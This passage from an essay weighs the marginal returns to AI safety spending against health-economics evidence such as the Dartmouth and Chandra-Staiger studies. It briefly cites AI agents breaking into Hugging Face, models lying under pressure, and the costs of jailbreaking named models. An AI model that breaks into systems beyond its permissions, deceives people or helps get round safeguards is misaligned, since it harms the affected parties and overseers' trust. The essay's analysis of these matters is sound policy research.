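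Gan's main result assumes that customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period. If the lab devotes a constant share of compute to safety, this limit allows a share of 14.8 percent, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If the lab does more of its safety work early, the probability falls to 51 percent under the same limit. In that plan, safety starts with more than a third of compute and returns to 5 percent halfway up the capability scale. Early safety work takes less service away from customers because the lab's models are weaker and it has less compute, and the resulting knowledge protects against almost all of the later danger.

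Returns diminish as the budget grows. With the best early-heavy plans Gan found, the probability falls to 36 percent if customers give up 34.5 percent of their services, and to 30 percent if they give up 69.1 percent. Each percent of services given up lowers the probability by about 2.1 percentage points over the first 11.5 percent, 0.7 points over the next 23 percent, and only 0.2 points over the last 34.6 percent.

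Part of that flattening comes from taking all the safety compute from customers. If the lab can also slow its capability research, the largest budget lowers the probability to 21 percent instead of 30. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new level of capability. At the 11.5 percent budget, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than a unit taken from customers. This advantage disappears if safety research is less than about 16 percent as productive as Gan assumes, because slowing down then mainly prolongs people's exposure to dangerous models.

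### Where the numbers come from

Several inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It estimated that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, which would fall to 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range and repeats the calculation with 25 percent. The early-heavy plan then lowers the risk to 14 percent.

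Gan uses the forecasters' 40 percent judgment to estimate how productive safety research is, interpreting it as the risk with a 12-month pause in capability research during which safety research continues. To produce that result, a year of safety research at the usual 5 percent share would have to add 1.03 to S, which lowers the total hazard of the later takeoff from 1.39 to 0.49. Danger during the pause adds 0.02, and the total of 0.51 corresponds to a probability of 40 percent. On this estimate, the early-heavy plan lowers the risk to 51 percent. It would lower the risk to 43 percent if the forecasters had said 30 percent, and only to 58 percent if they had said 50.

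Even a perfect judgment about the pause would show only the value of more time, not of more spending, because the safety share stays at 5 percent throughout. The value of a larger share depends on two other assumptions, that half of all learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest follows a square root. If nine tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, the pause would still leave a 40 percent risk, but a 20 percent safety share would leave a risk of 70 percent instead of 51. Gan therefore builds the slope of the curve into the model. The formula also rules out a flat curve, because a square root never becomes completely flat.

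The formula uses the share of compute, although a lab pays for the amount. Gan's lab has eight times as much compute at the end of the takeoff period as at the beginning, so 5 percent of its compute is also eight times as much by the end, yet it adds the same amount of knowledge each month. This assumption alone cuts the return per unit of compute by seven eighths.

Gan also counts danger only until the takeoff period ends, reasoning that an advanced AI still under control could help keep its successors safe. If danger continues after that, a constant-share plan with the same 11.5 percent budget leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe. The fall from 75 to 51 percent is best read as an illustration of how safety spending could work under one set of assumptions.

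### When labs respond by speeding up

A lab with competitors may respond to safer models by moving faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the model to three labs. Arriving early improves each lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three, but each lab accounts for only part of the danger its own speed adds.

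Gan then requires every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety and lets the labs choose their speed. They raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, which leaves nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 53.6 percent. It would have fallen to about 46 percent at unchanged speed, so faster racing cancels about a quarter of the gain. With a 20 percent safety share, the probability is 59 percent, compared with 51 percent at unchanged speed, and racing cancels about a third of the gain.

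The labs speed up because, as safety knowledge makes models safer, waiting another month removes less danger, while the prize for arriving early stays the same. If the labs could also agree on the speed that was best for them as a group, the 25 percent safety share would leave a risk of only 4.1 percent.

The same safety input therefore has two different returns. A test inside a single lab with a fixed release schedule would measure the larger return, while an industry-wide rule would achieve the smaller one unless it also limited speed. How much real labs would speed up in response is unknown. Gan assumes that labs with a 5 percent safety share choose to put half their compute into capability research, and sets the strength of competition to match.

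### A curve for everyday harms

Catastrophes are the hardest case for a model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, leaves them out and studies more ordinary failures, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice. One company provides a model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Accidents cost these firms money, and more safety training makes accidents rarer. A firm's cost per unit of output is

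c = a + b/n^β.

Here n is the effective amount of safety training data, measured so that the model starts at n = 1. a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost at the start, which training can remove. The exponent β determines how quickly training removes it.

Doubling the data multiplies the removable cost by 2^(−β). This cuts the cost by 50 percent if β is 1, by 29 percent if β is 0.5, and by 7 percent if β is 0.1. Doubling the data would cut it by less than 1 percent only if β were below about 0.0145.

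A high exponent also produces a flat curve, because it soon leaves little cost to remove. If β is 2, increasing n from 1 to 10 removes 99 percent of the removable cost. With either exponent, going from 10 to 20 removes less than 1 percent of the original cost. But about 97 percent of the harm remains at n = 10 with the low exponent, compared with only 1 percent with the high one. A lab that finds more training barely helps should therefore check how much harm remains, because it needs a different method if a lot remains but can spend the money elsewhere if little does.

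Tsoy's conclusions hold for any positive β, so they don't require an estimate of it. One conclusion is that the provider may spend too little on safety even when its training is very productive, because its safety work helps every firm that uses the model, but bargaining over fees gives the provider only part of the benefit. The competing firms, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits, because each hopes to gain customers by having fewer accidents than its rivals.

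### Crowding out

In the same model, one party's safety work can replace another's, an effect economists call crowding out. Each firm wants a certain total amount of safety training and pays for whatever the provider has not supplied. If a firm wants 100 units and the provider supplies 30, the firm adds 70. If the provider pays for 30 more units, bringing its share to 60, the firm adds only 40 and the total is still 100.

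A similar argument applies to AI labs and the charities that fund safety work. Labs have commercial reasons to pay for safety, since harmful models damage their reputation and lead to lawsuits and regulation. A lab that wanted only profit would fund safety until the last dollar spent on safety earned as much as the last dollar spent on capabilities. If a charity pays for something the lab would have bought anyway, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, the lab can spend the savings on capabilities.

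In a second version of the argument, safety work that prevents visible incidents also reduces the pressure for more safety work. Such incidents, like the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, make companies and governments take risks more seriously. The effect is like adding a second heater to a room with a thermostat: the first heater switches off sooner and the room gets no warmer. The argument also implies that preventing small incidents could do harm if a larger one would have persuaded governments to sign a treaty.

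Crowding out can make a donor's money useless even where the curve is steep. The lab in the earlier example prevents 60 incidents with $20 million and 65 with $30 million. If a charity gives it $10 million and the lab withdraws $10 million of its own, total spending stays at $20 million and the lab still prevents 60, although a real increase to $30 million would have prevented five more. We can therefore infer little from crowding out about whether a lab is on the flat of the curve.

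The commercial version assumes that a lab knows what its last safety dollar earns. Few labs are likely to know this, and Anthropic doesn't even assess its compute by individual workload. A lab that sets its safety budget by habit or by argument between teams may not reduce that budget when it receives outside help.

The argument also assumes that outside safety work replaces a lab's own. Some outside work, such as better testing software, makes a lab's own efforts cheaper, which can increase the total amount of safety work. In Tsoy's model, if β is 1 and the price of safety training falls by half, each firm wants 41 percent more of it. Giving one firm a modest amount of free training would leave its total unchanged.

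Crowding out is most plausible for routine product safety, which labs need to sell their models. It is much less plausible for catastrophic-risk research that has no near-term commercial use, because a lab seeking only profit would not have paid for it. Even if a lab would have done the work eventually, an outside funder may get it done sooner, and early knowledge is worth the most in Gan's model. People who care about severe harms may also do the work better than people whose job is to protect the company's reputation.

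In the thermostat version, labs cut their own safety work as the total rises, and they must respond very strongly to cancel most of an outside contribution. Suppose that labs drop one unit of their own work for each unit by which the total rises. If a charity adds 10 units, labs drop 5 and the total rises by 5. To cancel 9 of the 10 units, labs would have to drop 9 units for each unit by which the total rises. The offset is complete only if labs and governments keep relaxing until warning signs are as frequent as before, which may take years if institutions react slowly.

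Some safety work, such as the better monitoring in the earlier example, can raise recorded incidents even while actual incidents fall. By producing more warning signs, this spending could prompt more safety work later. Allowing incidents to happen in the hope that they lead to a treaty is also unwise, because incidents harm people, the next one could be large, and governments may respond badly or not at all.

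### What a healthy year costs

A reliable slope would still not tell a lab whether to spend more, because the lab also needs a price to compare it with.

The English health service has an unusually good estimate of how much health it gains when its spending rises. In *Methods for the Estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence Cost-Effectiveness Threshold* (2015), Karl Claxton and colleagues gave a central estimate of £12,936 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year in full health or its equivalent, such as two years at half quality.

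The health service has a limited budget, so money for a new drug comes out of other care. Suppose a drug costs £25,000 per QALY. Spending £1 million on it gains 40 QALYs, but the same money would have produced about 77 elsewhere in the service, so patients as a group lose about 37. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence could have recommended this drug, because it was generally accepting treatments that cost £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY at the time.

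Claxton's estimate also suggests that English health care was not on the flat of the curve, because another £13,000 still bought a year of healthy life. The researchers had better data on deaths than on quality of life, so they had to extrapolate from deaths to quality of life. In later work covering 2003 to 2012, some of the same researchers put the cost at between about £5,000 and £15,000 per QALY. Even the top of that range is below £20,000, so the case against paying £25,000 holds despite the uncertainty.

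A lab with a fixed safety budget could reason in the same way. It should move $1 million from red teaming to human review if the reviewers would prevent more harm with the money. To decide how large the whole budget should be, the lab needs a different price, the amount people would pay to avoid the harm.

### How much to spend on extinction risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones tries to calculate that larger budget for a whole country. He starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000.

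If s is the share of GDP that a country spends on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here δ is the risk of extinction, v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, and η is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones sets δ at 1 percent, v at 180 and η at 0.01, though the paper puts a question mark next to the value for η. With these values, the country should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk.

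In a fuller calculation, Jones assumes that the risk falls exponentially as spending rises, from 1 percent with no spending toward a lower limit of 0.5 percent. Spending a full year's GDP over ten years would lower the risk to 0.75 percent. With these values, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade.

Jones then varied the inputs at random in 10 million simulations. In Jones's slides from August 2025, the best share of GDP to spend on safety averages 8.1 percent. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. Raising the maximum risk from 2 percent to 10 percent increases the average to 20.7 percent.

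These results are too high for Jones's own inputs. Jones values removing all the removable risk at about 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158 percent of one year's GDP, more than twice that value. The equation compares the value of a life with one year of spending, although the spending lasts ten years.

Correcting the equation to count all ten years divides its benefit side by ten. With a 1 percent risk, the best choice is then to spend nothing, unless spending a year's GDP would remove more than about 80 percent of the removable risk. With a 5 percent risk and Jones's other values, the best choice is still to spend a very large amount, about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

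It also depends on effectiveness. With a 5 percent risk, the corrected equation gives these results:

| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Best annual spending |
|---|---|
| 28 percent or less | Nothing |
| 50 percent | About 8 percent of GDP |
| 99 percent | About 5.5 percent of GDP |

Spending falls in the last row because very effective work achieves most of its effect with less money. In the simulations, Jones drew values for effectiveness from between 0 and 99 percent.

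In 2002, the computer security economists Gordon and Loeb showed that, under broad assumptions, the best spending on protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. Calculating this limit doesn't require an estimate of how effective the protection is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the result to AI. By this rule, a company that expects its AI agents to cause $10 million of damage should spend at most about $3.7 million on controlling them.

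The limit applies to an exponential curve like Jones's. If the removable risk is worth 60 percent of a year's GDP, a country should spend at most 22 percent of a year's GDP to remove it, or 2.2 percent a year for ten years. That is another sign that 15.8 percent is too high. The limit is only a maximum, since the best amount to spend on an ineffective safeguard is zero. A lab that ignores harm to outsiders will calculate a much lower limit than a government would, because it counts fewer of the losses.

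### The number that every model needs

These models all need an estimate of how much harm falls when safety spending rises a little. Gan needs it to set the productivity of safety research and the shape of y, Tsoy's β describes it for safety training, and Jones needs it for the effectiveness of a country's spending. Claxton and colleagues estimated the equivalent for English health care from actual spending and health data. None of the AI models contains such an estimate, and Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how productive safety research is at reducing hazard.

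Expert opinion is a weak substitute. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to judge AI risks with and without practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. With such efforts, the experts' average severity ratings were 0.36 to 0.53 points lower on a five-point scale. Their estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, fell by 8 percentage points to 9 percent. The experts were judging a whole package of measures whose cost was not specified, so their answers can't be used to work out what the next dollar would buy.

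Gan's paper on risk ceilings shows what can depend on the missing number. In its example, a government promises that the monthly hazard will stay below a cap and that AI development will finish no more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times to reach the cap. If the lab puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the permitted delay of 12, and must also develop the model in that time. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months would be too short even if the lab did nothing else, and the government would have to break one of its promises.

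## Comparing high spenders with low spenders

The simplest way to estimate the missing slope is to compare organizations that spend a lot with those that spend little. In medicine, comparisons between American regions produced the best-known evidence that the curve is flat, but they also started a long dispute over what such comparisons can prove. Most of the objections apply even more strongly to AI labs.

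### The Dartmouth studies

Researchers at Dartmouth Medical School divided the United States into 306 regions according to where patients travel for major hospital care. Fisher (2009) reports that Medicare spending in 2006 varied more than threefold between these regions, and twofold after adjusting for prices and illness. Most of the variation came from differences in how much care similar patients received.

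In *The Implications of Regional Variations in Medicare Spending* (2003), Fisher, Wennberg and Stukel asked whether the extra care helped people live longer. They followed nearly a million Medicare patients with a heart attack, colorectal cancer or a hip fracture for up to five years. They ranked regions by what Medicare spent on people in their last six months of life. All of those people were close to death, so differences in their costs mostly reflected how local doctors practiced. Ranking regions by what the patients in the study cost would have been misleading because the sickest regions tend to spend the most, a problem that Skinner, Fisher and Wennberg call reverse causality.

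Patients in the highest-spending fifth of regions were about as ill at the start as patients in the lowest-spending fifth. They received about 60 percent more care but did not live longer.

| Patients | Change in the risk of death for each 10 percent of extra regional spending | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | +0.3 percent | −0.1 to +0.6 |
| Colorectal cancer | +1.2 percent | +0.4 to +1.9 |
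| Heart attack | +0.7 percent | +0.1 to +1.4 |

Quality of care was no better on most measures in the expensive regions, and several kinds of preventive care were worse.

Many readers took this as proof of a flat curve. With so many patients, the study was unlikely to miss a large benefit by chance. Even at the favorable end of the confidence interval for hip fracture, 10 percent more spending lowers deaths by only 0.1 percent. Fisher concluded that perhaps a third of medical care goes to services that don't necessarily improve health, according to the news report *More health care doesn't mean better health care, report says*. The Dartmouth team argued that Medicare could cut its spending by 30 percent without harming patients if expensive regions spent as little as cheap ones.

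Even an estimate with a narrow confidence interval can be biased by differences between regions that the records miss. Suppose patients in an expensive region are 5 percent more likely to die for reasons missing from their records, and the extra care lowers their risk by 5 percent. Death rates will then be almost the same as elsewhere, and the care will seem useless. Ranking regions by end-of-life spending reduces this problem but can't rule it out, because doctors in regions with sicker populations may also get used to treating patients more intensively.

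Critics also suspected that high spending reflected high prices or poverty. Skinner and Fisher replied that adjusting for prices made little difference outside New York City, and that poverty explained at most 4 percent of the variation in spending. Their reply supports their view that regions differ in how much care they provide. It defends the survival results less well, because a factor that has little effect on spending can still have a large effect on deaths.

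Regions also differ in how well they use money. Skinner and Staiger (2009), in *Technology Diffusion and Productivity Growth in Health Care*, found that extra spending on heart attacks brought positive but modest gains when technology stayed the same. How quickly hospitals adopted new treatments mattered much more. Hospitals that sped up their adoption improved outcomes four times as much as those that slowed down, and survival at slow adopters lagged by as much as a decade. If a region spends heavily but adopts slowly, researchers who compare regions by spending will attribute the effects of slow adoption to the spending.

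### How equal averages can hide high returns

Chandra and Staiger (2007), in *Productivity Spillovers in Health Care*, questioned whether the curve is flat. Trials consistently find that surgery helps heart attack patients. Intensive treatment also seems to bring larger benefits in the United States than in Canada, although American doctors use it much more. If the curve were flat, the country that uses it more should gain less from each additional procedure.

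Their model has two treatments, clot-dissolving drugs (treatment 1) and surgery (treatment 2), which here includes opening an artery with a balloon. A patient's chance of survival with treatment i is

Survivalᵢ = βᵢZ + αᵢPᵢ + εᵢ.

Z describes the patient's characteristics, such as age, and βᵢ is their effect on survival with treatment i. εᵢ covers anything else the doctor knows about the patient. Pᵢ is the share of local patients who get treatment i, and αᵢ measures how much local experience improves it. Experience helps because doctors learn from colleagues, hospitals invest in the equipment and staff they use most, and skilled surgeons move to places that do a lot of surgery. Because P₁ = 1 − P₂, an area that gets better at surgery gets worse at the alternative.

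The full model weighs survival against cost, but the mechanism is easier to see without costs. A doctor operates if surgery gives the patient a better chance of survival. The share of patients who have surgery affects how good local surgery is, which affects how many patients doctors choose to operate on. The area settles at a share that leads doctors to keep operating on that same share of patients, and there may be more than one such share.

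Suppose that α is 20 percentage points for both treatments, so a treatment given to 75 percent of patients gains 15 points and one given to 25 percent gains 5. Without this bonus, patients who are well suited to surgery have a 65 percent chance of survival with surgery and 45 percent with drugs. Patients suited to either treatment have a 55 percent chance with both, and patients suited to drugs have a 55 percent chance with drugs and much less with surgery. Two areas with identical patients could then settle into different patterns:

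| Patients | Area that favors surgery | Area that favors drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 25 suited to surgery | Surgery, 80 percent survive | Surgery, 70 percent survive |
| 50 suited to either | Surgery, 70 percent survive | Drugs, 70 percent survive |
| 25 suited to drugs | Drugs, 60 percent survive | Drugs, 70 percent survive |
| All 100 | 70 percent survive | 70 percent survive |

For patients suited to surgery, an operation raises survival from 50 to 80 percent in the first area and from 60 to 70 percent in the other. The first area's larger gain comes with a survival rate 10 points lower for patients suited to drugs. Average survival is the same in both areas, so the first area's extra spending appears wasted when only the averages are compared, since it does three times as many operations.

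If the curve were flat, surgery patients would gain less on average in the area that operates more, the opposite of what happens with learning. If experience made no difference and the first area only operated on more people, its 25 suitable patients would gain 20 points each and the other 50 would gain nothing. The average gain per operation would be 6.7 points there and 20 points in the area that operates less. With learning, the averages are 16.7 and 10 points respectively.

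Chandra and Staiger tested such predictions on the hospital records of more than 200,000 heart attack patients. Doctors tend to operate on healthier patients, so a direct comparison would make surgery look more effective than it is. They instead compared patients by how much farther they lived from a hospital equipped for the intensive treatment than from the nearest hospital without it. They judged the quality of nonsurgical care by the use of beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and help most heart attack patients. The results supported their model. Areas with more surgery had higher returns to it, but worse outcomes for the patients least suited to it, and overall survival was unrelated to the amount of surgery.

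The right response to high spending depends on why areas differ. Chandra and Staiger accept that if areas have identical patients, as in the example, the expensive area could copy the cheap one without lowering average survival. Survival could still fall at first. If the surgical area switched its 50 middle patients to drugs before its doctors had gained experience with drug treatment, those patients' survival would fall to 60 percent and the area's average to 65. If areas differ because their patients do, the areas that do the most surgery should do even more, because the benefit to their many surgical patients outweighs the harm to the rest.

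The result may not apply to medicine as a whole. The Incidental Economist points out that one would least expect useless care in emergencies, and that most recent growth in spending has been in outpatient care. Later work by Chandra and Staiger, summarized in *Long-term returns to local health-care spending*, found that some hospitals chose the wrong treatment because they misjudged what they were good at.

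AI labs could specialize in the same way. If a lab's best safety engineers work on blocking misuse, they learn from one another and build tools for that purpose, while oversight of the lab's own agents gets less attention. A second lab might do the reverse and have just as many incidents in total. Each would get high returns in its own specialty, but comparing their incident totals would not reveal those returns.

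### What a table of labs contains

A comparison of labs would ideally use data on both safety spending and harm. The closest public equivalent is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence available up to June 3, 2026. Each company's overall score is the average of its scores in six areas, including risk assessment and governance, on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The index also reports results on several benchmarks for each company's leading model at the time.

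| Company | Overall grade and score | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | CAIS average (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | not available | not available | not available |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
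| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 |

HELM Safety combines five tests of harmful or biased behavior. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies. The Center for AI Safety's CAIS average covers behaviors such as lying under pressure and answering dangerous virology questions.

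The table has no columns for spending or staff because few labs publish these figures. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff their safety research teams had. Z.ai answered "10+", while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers.

The safety share of publications is easier to obtain but harder to interpret. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. The analysis cautions that blog posts and listed papers aren't equivalent, and that Anthropic's share may be falling because it is publishing more about its products.

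Google DeepMind and xAI have the same averages on HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, although the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. This tie is poor evidence that Google DeepMind's safety work achieved nothing, because the company's HELM average appears to leave out a score of zero on a test of social bias. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70. But the test requires exact answers, so the zero may reflect how the model formatted its replies.

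Z.ai has the best AIR-Bench score and reports a safety team of ten or more, which suggests that safety is cheap, but a model can also do well on AIR-Bench by refusing too much. Z.ai's model scored 0.46, the lowest of the eight, on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model can be helpful as well as harmless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that addresses this problem by measuring both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.

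Deliberate attacks reveal much larger differences than ordinary benchmarks do. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to comply with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every area tested. A universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Testers found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

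### Why a few labs prove so little

Suppose six labs opened their books and a researcher ranked them by safety spending and by how few incidents they had. Spearman's rank correlation summarizes how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and otherwise

r = 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of labs and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. For six labs, r = 1 − 6D/210.

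Six labs can be ranked in 720 ways. If spending had no relation to incidents, all 720 would be equally likely. Only 12 of them have a D (the sum of squared rank differences) of 4 or less, so that the two rankings differ by at most two swaps of neighboring labs. Another 12 are equally close to complete disagreement. Together these make up 3.3 percent of the possibilities, which is within the usual 5 percent limit for significance. Allowing D to reach 6 would raise the share to 5.8 percent. To be significant, the correlation must therefore be at least 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89, in either direction.

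A real relation of moderate strength would usually fail this test. The result would hold if a few chance incidents made two labs with neighboring ranks swap places, but not if there were three such swaps.

The index allows a rough trial of the method with eight labs, where a correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant. Overall scores have a correlation of 0.66 with HELM Safety, 0.59 with AIR-Bench and 0.79 with the CAIS results. Only the last is significant, and it depends on Mistral, which ranks last in every column. Without Mistral, it falls to 0.68, below the 0.79 needed for seven labs. The overall scores also measure practices rather than spending. Some of the agreement arises because the experts saw the benchmark results before they graded the labs.

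### Danger, wealth and disclosure

Comparing more labs would not remove confounding, in which a third factor affects both spending and outcomes. One such factor is how dangerous a lab's models are. Labs test their most dangerous models the most, just as doctors do more for their sickest patients. FAR.AI, for example, mentions a lab that delayed a release until it had stronger safeguards against biological and cyber misuse.

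Suppose one lab has a weak model that would cause 80 incidents without safeguards. It spends $10 million on safety and has 50 incidents. Another lab has a powerful model that would cause 200 incidents without safeguards. It spends $40 million and also has 50. If the second lab had spent only $10 million and achieved the same proportional reduction as the first, it would have had 125 incidents. The extra $30 million would then have prevented 75 incidents, although it seems to have prevented none when we compare the two labs' totals.

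Wealth can bias the comparison the other way. A rich lab can afford both a stronger model and a larger safety team. Because stronger models do better on many safety benchmarks, the safety team may get credit for results that come from general ability. Whether a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are public also complicates the comparison. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that models with public weights did worst in a recent comparison of how AI agents behave. Their developers may have spent less on safety, but they also differ from Anthropic and OpenAI in wealth, country and business model.

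Researchers normally adjust for such factors, but six labs are too few for that. A regression on safety spending, model capability and revenue must estimate four numbers, including a baseline, from six observations. The estimated effect of spending would have to exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant, compared with about 2 in a large study. Danger and wealth also bias the raw comparison in opposite directions, so without adjusting for both, researchers can't tell whether it overstates or understates the benefit of safety spending.

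Differences in disclosure affect both the companies' safety grades and their records of harm. Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor transparency. A company with good but secret safeguards will get a low grade. Better monitoring tends to find more incidents, and being open about them may make a company's record of harm longer still. Anthropic's record in the index, for example, includes a hacking campaign that the company detected, investigated and made public in 2025.

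### When one lab's work protects another's users

In Chandra and Staiger's model, experience spreads among doctors within an area. Safety knowledge also spreads between labs, so a low spender can benefit from a high spender's work. Economists call this a spillover, and it makes comparisons between labs misleading even when the labs differ only in their spending.

Suppose a lab spends $30 million to develop a safeguard that prevents 40 of its incidents. It publishes the method, and a second lab copies it for $2 million and prevents 30. Together, the labs prevented 70 incidents for $32 million, or about $460,000 each. But comparing the first lab with the second gives a figure of $2.8 million per incident, because the first spent $28 million more and prevented only 10 more. If the second lab had also prevented 40, the comparison would have shown no benefit from the first lab's extra spending.

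*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that such spillovers are likely to be large. Safety research mostly produces ideas and algorithms, which other companies can copy more easily than a factory. One example is training a model on human judgments of its answers. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of this method, and frontier labs still rely on methods developed from it. A company founded later could use the method without paying to invent it.

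New safety research also has high fixed costs, which a lab must pay before it gets any benefit. If a method costs $30 million to develop, a lab that stops at $15 million may gain nothing. The curve can therefore be flat at the beginning as well as at the end, and two low spenders may have equally poor results even if one has spent twice as much as the other. The fixed cost per user is lower for a lab with many users. A $30 million method costs $3 per user for a lab with 10 million users, but 3 cents per user for a lab with a billion.

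Trout concludes that competing labs probably do too little exploratory safety research, since each would bear the cost while its rivals shared the benefit. The shortfall is probably largest for rare catastrophes, so Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes compulsory insurance against them through a single insurer or an association owned by the labs. Either could fund research for all its members, so fewer of the benefits would go to companies that had not paid. Trout doubts it would pay for speculative new ways of building AI. Trout argues from economic theory and the nature of the research, and does not measure how much labs benefit from their rivals' work.

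The security tests suggest that spillovers are incomplete. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found had a known defense already in use at other labs. Grok and Gemini remained easy to break even though these defenses were public. Similarly, some hospitals in Skinner and Staiger's study were slow to adopt treatments that worked elsewhere. Copying a defense takes engineers and computing power, and a lab may not want safeguards that slow its model or annoy its users.

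Harm can spill over too. If a lab's new safeguard turns away 40 attackers and 30 of them succeed with a rival's model, the difference between the labs' incident counts changes by 70, while the total falls by only 10. Comparing the labs would greatly overstate the safeguard's value. A researcher would have to count incidents across the whole industry to know which kind of spillover was larger.

### What such comparisons are good for

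Comparisons between labs can still rule out very large effects. If every doubling of safety spending halved incidents, a lab that spends ten times as much as another would have a tenth as many, other things equal. If the two labs have similar numbers, spending can have that effect only if some other difference between them multiplies the bigger spender's incidents by about ten. For harms such as fraud, researchers could check whether a difference in users or model ability is anywhere near that large. Statisticians used the same reasoning in 1959 to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer, pointing out that any hidden cause would have to be about nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

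Comparisons between labs are more informative when they separate kinds of harm, as Chandra and Staiger separated kinds of patients. In the CAIS results, Anthropic's model failed to refuse dangerous virology questions 42 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for OpenAI's. But OpenAI's model lied under pressure in 10 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for Anthropic's. The averages hide both differences. Anthropic might learn more from OpenAI's work on honesty than from its total budget, and OpenAI might likewise learn more from Anthropic's work on biology.

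The jailbreak results suggest that a lab with weak safeguards may get a higher return from adopting published defenses than from new research. xAI, for example, could test this cheaply by adding one defense at a time to Grok and rerunning the same attacks after each change. If the cost of breaking the model rose from $58 to several thousand dollars, xAI would learn that additional safety spending could still bring it large returns, at least for this kind of misuse.

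## Thresholds and chance assignment

Comparisons between organizations mislead mainly because big spenders differ from small ones in ways that also affect harm. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which an input varies almost at random without the researcher's intervention. For example, a rule may give extra care to patients on one side of a cutoff, or chance may decide which hospital or doctor a patient gets. AI labs also sort cases by cutoffs and assign them to whichever reviewer is free, so they could apply the same methods to their own records.

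### Newborns at 1,500 grams

Doctors classify a newborn who weighs less than 1,500 grams (about 3.3 pounds) as having "very low birth weight", and babies with that label tend to get more care. A baby of 1,490 grams should be almost exactly as healthy as one of 1,510. If their outcomes differ sharply, the extra care is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity.

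Almond, Doyle and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care*, used it on American births. Although heavier babies normally survive more often, babies just below the cutoff were about one percentage point less likely to die within a year than babies just above it, of whom 5.5 percent died. Hospitals spent roughly $40,000 on each baby just above the cutoff and about $4,000 more on each baby just below it.

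The marginal return is the jump in the outcome divided by the jump in the input:

return = (Y₁ − Y₀)/(X₁ − X₀).

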